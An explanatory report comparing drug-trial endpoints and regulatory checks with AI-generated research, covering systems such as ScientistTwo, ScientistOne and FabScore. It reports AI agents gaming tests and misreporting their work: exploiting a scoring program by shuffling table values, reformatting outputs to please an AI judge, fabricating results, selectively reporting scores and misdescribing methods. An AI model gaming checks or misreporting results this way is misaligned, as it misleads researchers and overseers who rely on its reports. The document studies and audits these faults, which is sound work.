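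Lecanemab makes amyloid a more credible surrogate than it was in 2021, though the drug's benefit was less than half a point on the same 18-point scale. It doesn't settle whether aducanumab worked. The critics' best objection is that the FDA already had two trials that measured patients' decline, and it turned to the surrogate when their results conflicted. A surrogate is most useful when the outcome is still unknown, and it is a poor way to resolve a conflict between two outcome trials. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so we may never know whether the drug worked.

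### Benchmark scores as a surrogate

A benchmark score, like a blood test, is quick, cheap and usually related to the outcome people want, which in machine learning is a method that works on new problems. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built at Google that tries to beat published machine-learning methods. The system starts from a paper, looks for weaknesses in its method, invents alternatives and tests them first on part of the benchmark and then on all of it. It then removes parts of the new method one at a time to see which ones matter, and writes a paper. A run takes two to three days and costs about $3,800.

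ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of 107 problems from leading conferences. The average improvement among those 86 was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains raise the average. The percentages also depend on the measure. For example, one of ScientistTwo's methods detects images unlike those a model was trained on. Its average false alarm rate was 2.17%, compared with 3.76% for the published method, an improvement of 42%. On another standard measure of the same task, the score rose from 99.30 to 99.56, an improvement of about 0.3%.

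The four problems in the earlier table have close equivalents in AI-generated science. Nam and colleagues compare ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a rival system that tries to improve a single chosen number. In one case, AutoSOTA made a program 16.7% faster by cutting the calculations that keep its answers within required limits, and nobody measured whether the answers still met those limits. This is the problem of a separate harmful effect, which torcetrapib may also have had. In another case, AutoSOTA left the model unchanged but changed how its outputs were shown to the AI judge that scored them, which broke the link between score and quality. The gain disappeared on a rerun. These examples come from a competitor of AutoSOTA, but they are specific enough for others to check.

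ScientistTwo has a useful safeguard against the first problem, a score that improves for reasons unrelated to the claimed idea. One of its methods beat the published method on five of six measures, but the system rejected it because its own tests showed that the gain came from general training techniques. The image method, Procrustes-DS, also lost most of its original design this way. It is named after two techniques that the agent later removed or replaced because they added almost nothing.

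### An AI reviewer that became too easy to please

ScientistTwo also uses an AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, to improve its papers. ScholarPeer criticises a draft, and ScientistTwo then runs more experiments and revises the text, for up to two rounds. Nam and colleagues then had the papers rated by a second AI reviewer, from Stanford, which had given ScientistTwo no feedback. The table shows how many of 49 ScientistTwo papers each reviewer would accept. These 49 began from papers highlighted at the 2026 ICML conference. The last row shows the 64 human papers that ScientistTwo's problems came from.

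| Papers | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by Stanford's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 47% | 49% |
| ScientistTwo, after one round | 80% | 73% |
| ScientistTwo, after two rounds | 94% | 69% |
| Human papers | 80% | 97% |

The first round helped with both reviewers, so the extra experiments and revisions probably improved the papers, or at least made them more appealing to AI reviewers in general. The second round helped only with the reviewer whose criticisms ScientistTwo had been answering. The fall from 73% to 69% amounts to two papers and could easily be chance.

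Both reviewers put the human papers well ahead of ScientistTwo's first drafts. After two rounds of revision, ScholarPeer preferred ScientistTwo's papers, but Stanford's reviewer still preferred the human ones by a wide margin. Repeated revision to satisfy ScholarPeer had made its rating a poor way to compare the two groups.

Stanford's reviewer is a better test, but it is also a surrogate and may share some of ScholarPeer's weaknesses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another study in which 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. Nam and colleagues asked nine experienced researchers to compare 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers, and the researchers rated the two groups equal overall. That is stronger evidence of quality than an AI rating, but it still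 measures how a paper reads to an expert, not whether its method works elsewhere.

### What ScientistTwo's audits establish

Nam and colleagues ran four integrity checks on the same 49 papers. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in all 49, and they found no cheating on the benchmark, no invented references among 1,814, and no paper that described a different method from the one in its code. Without the agents that find and fix such faults, 11 of 50 papers misdescribed their methods. If the checks are accurate, this is a large improvement on the papers that Lee and colleagues audited, although Nam and colleagues used a looser standard. They counted only a fundamentally different algorithm as a mismatch, whereas Lee and colleagues could fail a paper for a single wrong number.

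The audits provide much less evidence about whether the new methods are better. In the published example, for Procrustes-DS, the auditing agent confirmed the new method's numbers exactly but, as instructed, did not check the baseline's. A claim that one method beats another depends on both sets of numbers. The rerun also used the same trained model, so it didn't test whether the advantage would remain after training with a different random seed.

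The example's final score on CIFAR-10, one of the image collections used in the final test, also probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A second audit confirmed that the code did not fit the method to the test data, but the agent had redesigned the method after seeing an earlier version do badly on CIFAR-10. Human researchers often redesign their methods in this way too.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces the four checks and states that they test whether a paper's claims match its files, not whether the science is correct or new. A reference passes if the cited work exists, even if it doesn't support the claim.

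The checks can also miss cheating. In one task, an agent had to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check that values stayed in the right columns. Three systems, including ScientistOne, exploited this by moving values between columns. A score obtained this way can still be reproducible. Only one of five AI judges noticed the trick in ScientistOne's code, so its paper passed.

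### Does a better score predict a better finding?

Benchmark scores are one stand-in that researchers have partly tested. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one. The old scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, even though they overstated accuracy on new images. This is encouraging, but the new images came from similar sources and people developed the models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of data or for agents that run thousands of experiments against one score.

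Reviewers' ratings have a weaker record. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence looked back at papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and found that, among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no correlation with later citations. Citations are an imperfect stand-in for usefulness, but the result gives little reason to assume that an AI trained to imitate reviewers could predict which papers will matter.

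Nam and colleagues do not report whether outside groups have replicated or used ScientistTwo's methods, which were only a few months old in December 2026. Two of the system's own experiments suggest that success will vary by method. A forecasting method reduced average error by 2.5% on its main benchmarks and by 5.6% on a separate collection of data, without retraining. TabHarmony, a method for improving predictions from tables of data, did less well with a second underlying model. On 50 datasets, it helped on 9, hurt on 5 and made no meaningful difference on 36.

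The 86 successes would be a good sample for a version of the trial-level test. Independent teams could try each method on data and models that ScientistTwo never used, then check whether larger benchmark gains or higher AI ratings had predicted larger gains there. They would need to include the methods with small gains and low ratings, because testing only the high-scoring methods can't show whether the scores separate good methods from bad ones.

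## Which checkpoints in drug trials were gamed, and which held?

A well-chosen endpoint gives little protection if the sponsor can swap it for another after seeing the results. Checks on swapped and hidden results have worked best at the FDA, which receives the trial plans and raw data and can refuse approval. Medical journals, where authors choose what to submit and editors have often failed to enforce their own rules, have had the least success. The cost of trials has also discouraged companies from testing drugs they expect to fail, a protection that cheap AI research largely lacks.

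### Naming the endpoint in advance

Preregistration means recording a study's hypothesis, outcome and analysis before anyone knows the results. In 2000, the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers name a trial's primary outcome, the endpoint that decides whether it succeeded. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trial results from before and after that year. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The third row of the table counts only those trials whose primary outcome was a clinical event, such as a heart attack or death.

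| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before publication | 0 of 30 | 25 of 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| The same, clinical events only | 7 of 14 (50%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 60% | 64% |

About the same share of earlier and later trials used a placebo, so a harder comparison doesn't explain the fall in the success rate. The decline in surrogate endpoints doesn't explain it either. More than half of the earlier trials used one, compared with four of the later trials, but the success rate fell just as sharply among trials that measured clinical events.

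Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. This is the best evidence that preregistration had an effect, because if researchers had been free to present those findings as their main results, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, much as before 2000.

The fall could have other explanations. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Some of the ideas may also have been worse. Five of the later trials tested oestrogen in women, so a single mistaken theory could account for a fifth of the sample. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the registry opened. Their researchers can have registered them only after work had begun, which is a weaker safeguard. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge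 that they can't show cause and effect. Preregistration probably explains part of the fall, but how much is unknown.

### Switched outcomes in five leading journals

A public record of the planned outcome helps only if someone compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

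The team counted disclosed changes as correct, but still found discrepancies in 58 trials. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of more than five per trial. If five added outcomes were unrelated, a useless drug would have about a 12% chance of a favourable result on at least one of them, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome.

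The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 of 2 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter. Its editors replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. *The Lancet* published most of the letters, after an average delay of 150 days.

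Not every discrepancy misleads readers, since authors may leave out a minor secondary outcome for lack of space. The team did not judge whether a change made a drug look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite covered 27 studies of outcome switching, and in the median study 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies checked whether switching affected statistical significance, and found that it favoured significant results in half the trials.

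### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

Unpublished trials can also mislead readers. Measuring this effect requires a list of all the trials, which the FDA has for the drugs it approves. Sponsors must register with the agency any trial they intend to use in an application and describe its methods in advance. They later report the results from those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

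*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published papers.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

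Of the 51 trials in published papers, 48 (94%) were presented as positive. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%). Eleven of the trials published as positive had shown no significant benefit on their planned primary outcome. Nine of those papers omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

Across all the evidence in the FDA's files, the drugs beat placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. In the published papers, the average advantage was 0.41, about a third more. The study could not establish whether authors had withheld the missing trials or editors had rejected them. The problem extended beyond antidepressants. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, describes a study of 33 applications for new drugs of many kinds, in which a quarter of the trials, mostly those with unfavourable results, were unpublished.

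Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive and 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative. By the same paper's count, journals had reported only 11% of the older drugs' negative trials as negative. The journals' exaggeration of the drugs' efficacy fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

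The improvement followed new rules on registration. In 2004, an international group of medical editors announced that their journals would require trials to be registered, and the number of registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 US law then required sponsors to register many trials and post results. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have helped. However, officials have barely enforced the law and had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected by the time of the update.

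One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones. Only the positive trials appeared in journals, where the drug's apparent benefit was 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's files. The FDA knew about all seven trials and approved the drug. A sponsor can run more than the usual two trials. If two successes were always enough for approval, a useless drug would have about a 1.2% chance of approval after seven trials, roughly 20 times its chance after two. The real risk is presumably lower because the agency can take the failures into account, but seeing all the evidence protects patients only if it does so.

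### Why Phase 3 has so many successes

Registries also make it easier to look for manipulated statistics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug does nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. If researchers p-hack, meaning they adjust their analyses until the results just pass, p-values will cluster just below 5%. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, text-mined published papers and found signs of p-hacking throughout science, although its effect seemed small compared with the real effects under study.

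Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for the same pattern in 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no spike just past the significance threshold, but they did find a suspicious rise in significant results between phases. In company trials, 46% of primary results were significant in Phase 2 and 71% in Phase 3. In trials led by universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors, the share was 35% in both phases.

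A rise like this can occur without manipulation, because companies stop testing drugs that do badly. Suppose 46 of 100 drugs succeed in Phase 2, and companies take 23 of those and 9 of the other 54 into Phase 3. If every drug then repeated its earlier result, 23 of the 32, or 72%, would succeed.

To see how much of the rise this could explain, Adda and colleagues linked Phase 2 trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how much a good Phase 2 result raised a drug's chance of reaching Phase 3, and from that calculated what share of Phase 3 results should be significant.

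| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of significant results | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Explained by dropping weak drugs | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Unexplained | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

Dropping weak drugs explains nearly all of the rise for large companies, and the remaining 3.4 points could be chance. Smaller companies continued with weak drugs more often, so they should have had more Phase 3 failures, yet they reported few. The number of Phase 3 results they reported also jumped at the significance threshold and stayed high above it, as would happen if some companies withheld results that fell short. Small companies may have more to gain from hiding a failure and less reputation to lose.

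This evidence is indirect because the method assumes that a drug will score about as well in Phase 3 as it did in Phase 2. Phase 3 trials are usually larger, which makes real effects easier to detect, but early results that were partly due to luck tend to weaken. The unexplained share could therefore be too high or too low, though neither problem obviously explains the gap between large and small companies.

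### What inspectors found

None of these comparisons would detect a well-made forgery, but FDA inspectors who visit trial sites can catch one by checking the data against patients' records. In the 2013 fiscal year, about 2% of 644 inspections ended in the most serious rating, which typically leads the agency to exclude the site's data.

Journal readers rarely learn that inspectors found serious violations in a trial. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found such violations at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. Only 3 of the 78 papers from those trials mentioned the problems, and Seife found no later corrections or retractions. For 59 of the papers, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication.

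Inspectors gave their worst rating to 8 of the 16 sites they visited in RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, for faults such as discarding medical records. The FDA judged the entire trial unreliable, but the published paper gave no indication of this. By June 2015, according to the drug bulletin Prescrire, six systematic reviews and 86 articles had cited the paper. In a cancer trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, yet none of the trial's papers mentioned the fraud or the death.

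The 57 trials are not a random sample, because officials had blacked out so much of the documents that most of the roughly 600 trials in them could not be identified. A violation at one site may also make little difference to a large trial, but sometimes it matters a great deal. In a trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's data, the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

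### Why an expensive trial deters bluffing

The cost of a trial can deter companies from making false claims. Suppose a company knows its drug is useless. A trial costs *C*, approval is worth *R*, and a useless drug passes with probability *α*, the false positive rate. On average, the company makes *αR* − *C* by running the trial, which is a loss whenever *α* is less than *C*/*R*.

With a 2.5% false positive rate, a $50 million trial of an ineffective drug loses money on average even if approval is worth $1 billion, because the expected winnings are only $25 million. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, calculated that a false positive rate of up to about 15% would still deter companies from running an average Phase 3 trial on a drug they know doesn't work.

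The result depends heavily on how much approval is worth. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) compares three simplified approval standards, assuming trials cost $50 million in total. The last three columns of the table show the average profit or loss from testing a placebo, for three values of approval.

| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
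|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The third standard is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues note that the agency approved aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Under the two-trial standard, a bluff pays only if the drug would be extraordinarily profitable. Many estimates put Phase 3 costs well above $50 million, which would strengthen the deterrent. So would lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, which the model leaves out.

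However, companies seldom know that a drug is useless, and the deterrent is weaker for drugs that have only a small chance of working. If a single trial has 80% power and a 2.5% false positive rate, costs $50 million, and would earn $1 billion if it succeeded, it is worth running for any drug with more than about a 3% chance of working. Among drugs at that break-even point, about half of the positive results would be false.

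*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) develops the idea that a regulator can use a company's decision to pay for a trial as evidence. A company that expects to profit must believe its chance of success is at least *C*/*R*, which is 5% in this example. False successes can account for at most 2.5 percentage points of that chance, so if companies judge their chances accurately, at most half of the successes are false. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would lower this limit to 10%.

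### When a test costs ten dollars

Suppose a run by an AI agent costs $10 and an accepted result is worth $1,000 to the person who submits it. At a 2.5% false positive rate, a worthless claim earns $25 on average, for a profit of $15. Submitting worthless claims loses money only if the false positive rate is below 1%. More expensive runs are a better deterrent. With ScientistTwo's cost of about $3,800 and the same 2.5% rate, a worthless claim would lose money on average for any reward below $152,000.

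An earlier draft of the theory, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), argued that the supply of bad proposals may be almost unlimited, because anyone can think up thousands of ideas. In drug development, the cost of a trial keeps most bad proposals out, but an agent that works entirely on a computer can generate ideas and test them cheaply.

Bluffing becomes even more profitable when one experiment provides many chances to succeed. If a company could win approval on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, a single $50 million trial would give a useless drug a 40% chance of a lucky result, worth $400 million on average. Running 20 separate trials would cost $1 billion, more than the company could expect to win. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026) show in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the less costs rise with the number of hypotheses, the stricter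 the threshold for multiple tests needs to be. Once an AI agent has set up an experiment, another analysis often costs almost nothing, so its users need close to the full correction, which divides the allowed false positive rate by the number of tests.

An agent can also keep collecting data and stop when the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to reward evidence as it accumulates without making this profitable. One version uses a score that starts at 1 and, for a useless drug, does not rise on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A useless drug's score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the experiment lasts. If a trial cost $50 million, a regulator could grant market rights worth $500 million at a score of 20, and a further $2.5 billion at 100. For a useless drug,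 each reward would be worth at most $25 million on average, so the company could not expect a profit no matter when it stopped.

These calculations assume the data are real. Someone who invents results may avoid the cost of the experiment and pass any statistical test. A high cost therefore deters bluffing only if someone can verify that the experiment took place.

### Who holds the evidence, and who enforces the rules

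The next table ranks the checkpoints from strongest to weakest. No study has compared them directly, so the order is a judgement based on the evidence above. The table omits the cost of trials, which acts as a check without anyone examining the evidence.

| Checkpoint | Who controls the evidence | Who enforces the rule | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Sponsor collects it, but the FDA has the plans in advance and the raw data | FDA, by refusing approval | Exposed the hidden and switched results in antidepressant trials |
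| FDA inspections | Investigators keep the records, but inspectors can read them | FDA, by excluding data or taking action against investigators | Caught falsified data, but few readers of journals found out |
| Public registration | Sponsor writes the entry, and anyone can read it | Journals, by refusing unregistered trials; officials, who rarely collect fines | Reporting improved, but gaps remain |
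| Journals' checks on outcomes | Authors, though the planned outcomes are often public | Editors, who often don't | Discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials |
| The choice of what to publish | Sponsors, authors and editors | For most of the period, nobody | Most negative antidepressant trials missing or presented as positive |

Overdue confirmatory trials after accelerated approval show that even the FDA's rules work poorly when it doesn't enforce them.

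A paper by an AI agent usually starts near the bottom of this table, because the person running the agent decides which runs to disclose and which papers to submit, and reviewers often have only the manuscript.

Journals can catch more false data by asking for the data underlying a trial. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined trials that researchers had submitted to it. When he had each patient's data, he judged that 44% of the trials contained false data, a figure that *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* also cites. When he had only the manuscript, he found false data in 2%. The journal did not choose at random which authors to ask for data, so the two groups may have had different rates of fraud. But a gap that large suggests that someone who reads only the paper would miss most false data.

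## Can AI systems check the work of other AI systems?

AI systems can find many of the faults in AI-generated papers if they can also read the code and logs. With only the paper, they are fairly good at finding errors visible in the text but bad at detecting results that the code never produced. Many tests of these checkers don't measure false alarms. Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a paper that several of them approve may still be wrong.

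### Faults that a paper can hide

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into development, misusing measures of success, and choosing what to report after seeing the test scores. The researchers tested the agents on a newly invented puzzle about strings of coloured shapes, which could not have appeared in their training data.

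To study how AI systems choose benchmarks, the team offered them 20 versions of the puzzle under code names, with the best earlier score on each. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four on the list, whichever versions they were. The AI Scientist v2 tended to pick easy versions. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices when it could see the earlier scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

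To test for leakage, researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items a wrong label, so that a method without leakage would score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither agent trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had made up its own dataset or used only part of the one provided, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. The agents also didn't pick the more flattering of two equally valid measures, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first.

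The clearest fault was in how the systems chose what to report. Luo and colleagues took five versions of a project and reversed their test scores, so that the version that had done worst in development had the best test score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose that version in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%.

The team then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

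| Fault | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the model was right about leakage 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. With the logs and code as well, it was right 80.0% of the time. The test's design explains part of this gain. The agents hadn't leaked any data, so the team planted the fault by changing the code and logs, where someone reading only the paper could hardly find it. The model was also told which fault to look for, unlike an auditor of real papers.

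The false alarms would be a serious problem. If one paper in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the papers flagged by a checker with the overall rates in the last row would have that fault, even with the logs. Passing the check would multiply the ratio of sound to faulty papers by about 3, compared with 16 for a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Without the logs, passing would hardly change the ratio. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, cheap model even in 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

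### A reviewer's view and a regulator's

A journal reviewer usually has only the manuscript, while the FDA can check a trial's plan, raw data and patient records. An AI checker that can read an agent's logs and code is closer to the FDA's position. It has an advantage over a checker that reads only the paper, similar to the advantage John Carlisle had at *Anaesthesia* when he could see each patient's data.

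The logs still fall short of what a drug regulator can demand. Whoever ran the agent decides which logs to hand over and can leave out whole runs. The agent may also have written some of the records. In a drug trial, the investigators keep records that the sponsor doesn't control, and a sponsor who leaves out a failed trial has usually already registered it. A checker would need something equivalent, such as a list of all the runs and logs that the computing system writes automatically and the agent can't edit.

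### Checking numbers by running the code

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool that uses a coding agent, an AI system that can read and run programs, to check a paper one result at a time. (Hui Chen also led MLR-Bench, the 2025 audit that found made-up results.) The agent lists each number in the tables and results section, and each figure label, as a separate claim. It looks in the code and stored results for anything that contradicts a claim, and runs the code if reading doesn't settle the question. Then it marks each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated.

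"Fabricated" here means any mismatch between the paper and what the code does, including an honest mistake in a formula. Some cases are much worse. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its code generated that figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Another claimed a difference of about 10 percentage points when its results file recorded 2.2.

The team applied FabScore to 144 AI-generated papers containing 6,978 claims. FabScore verified half, marked 21% as fabricated and could not settle the other 29%, often because code was missing or would take too long to run. The share marked as fabricated ranged from 54% for MLR-Agent, which Chen helped build in 2025, to 0.4% for FARS, a 2026 system.

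Six human experts checked the mismatches the tool reported in 30 papers. When the tool used Claude Code as its coding agent, the experts confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. When it used OpenAI's Codex on the same papers, they confirmed 270 of 337, or 80.1%. The experts did not search for mismatches that the tool had missed, so its recall, the share of all mismatches that it finds, is unknown. The Codex result suggests it is low. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently, Claude Code must have missed at least 128 of the 270 mismatches that Codex correctly found. The 21% is therefore probably an underestimate.

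Ordinary AI reviewers missed far more mismatches. Some of the papers came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author, which also used AI reviewers. FabScore found 1,027 mismatches in 38 of these papers, and the reviews raised concerns about 13.8% of them. Reviews that caught something usually pointed to a contradiction within the paper, and only 4% of them pointed to a difference between the paper and its code. Of the 27 accepted papers with available code, 59% contained at least one mismatch.

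### Tying each statement to a source

Google's ScientistOne, now called the Science One Framework, tries to prevent these mismatches while the agent is writing. According to Meng and colleagues, the system first drafts its paper as a set of claims, each tagged with a line in the experiment log, a score file, a reference or another result. A program confirms that every tagged item exists and that the main score matches the one recorded during the experiments. An AI critic then looks for contradictions, exaggeration and unfair comparisons. The system softens or drops claims that fail, writes the prose, and checks each claim against its source again, because writing can introduce errors.

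In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the log lines cited for them. Most of the 12 failures were harmless, such as a hardware specification that the checker had mistaken for a result. But the check accepts any number within 5% of the logged value. ScientistOne beat human experts by only 1.3% on one task, so an error larger than the improvement could pass.

Meng and colleagues also audited ScientistOne and four rival systems on five problems in computer engineering. Each system wrote 15 papers. To check the scores, the team reran the submitted code and allowed a difference of 1%, or more where results varied a lot from run to run. They left one problem out of this check because its scores depend on the hardware.

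| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke the task's rules | References that don't exist | Method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

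Google built the winner, designed the audit and adapted the rivals to the tasks. Most of the rule-breaking by The AI Scientist v2 came from a poor fit between its usual way of working and these tasks, so the adaptation mattered. People confirmed the faults flagged in the first three checks, so the rivals' failures there are probably real. But nobody searched systematically for faults the audit had missed, and the audit recorded no rule-breaking by ScientistOne, even in the paper that exploited the scoring program by moving values between columns.

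The one ScientistOne paper whose method didn't match its code described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model. The code was a simple routing procedure that used no language model, yet the paper had passed the system's own verifier. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's announcement of the system, gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of a method that rival systems falsely described. According to the paper about ScientistOne, the phrase came from ScientistOne itself.

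Tracing a claim to a source also doesn't reveal why the agent chose that result over others. In four papers by The AI Scientist v2, the audit found that the agent had reported a score from a different version of its code, usually a better one. Luo and colleagues had provoked the same fault in their experiment. It was easy to catch because the score belonged to the wrong code, but an agent that tried 50 methods and accurately reported the best would pass the audit.

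*OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research agent with built-in checks for this problem, which are ordinary programs. The agent can't finish a stage until it passes them or runs out of steps. Over 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections were about how the agent selected results. Typically, it had run many analyses and the draft presented one that had not reached significance as a finding. Only one rejection was for a number without a proper source.

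### What AI reviewers find in the text

AI reviewers that read only the paper have improved quickly. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its criticisms matched a known error. Most other models found almost none of the errors.

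A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested AI systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and spends more computing time on difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2025 result, because the new test left out most kinds of error and used a more flexible grader. Google was also testing its own tool.

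The test didn't count false alarms, but Google surveyed authors who had used an earlier version before submitting to two computer science conferences. At ICML, 35% of the 733 who replied said it had found a significant gap in their theory. Only 65% said its comments were mostly or entirely factual, and at STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, the figure was 56%. Authors can dismiss a wrong comment fairly easily, but it would do more harm if a journal used it to reject their paper.

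Other researchers plant errors in papers so that they know what a reviewer should find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them, and 11 systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported every measure. No system flagged that these were missing, although a regulator would require both pieces of information in a drug trial.

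In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and measured false alarms on clean copies. For most of the 12 AI reviewers, fewer than 10% of their clear objections were wrong. The choice of model made the largest difference. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

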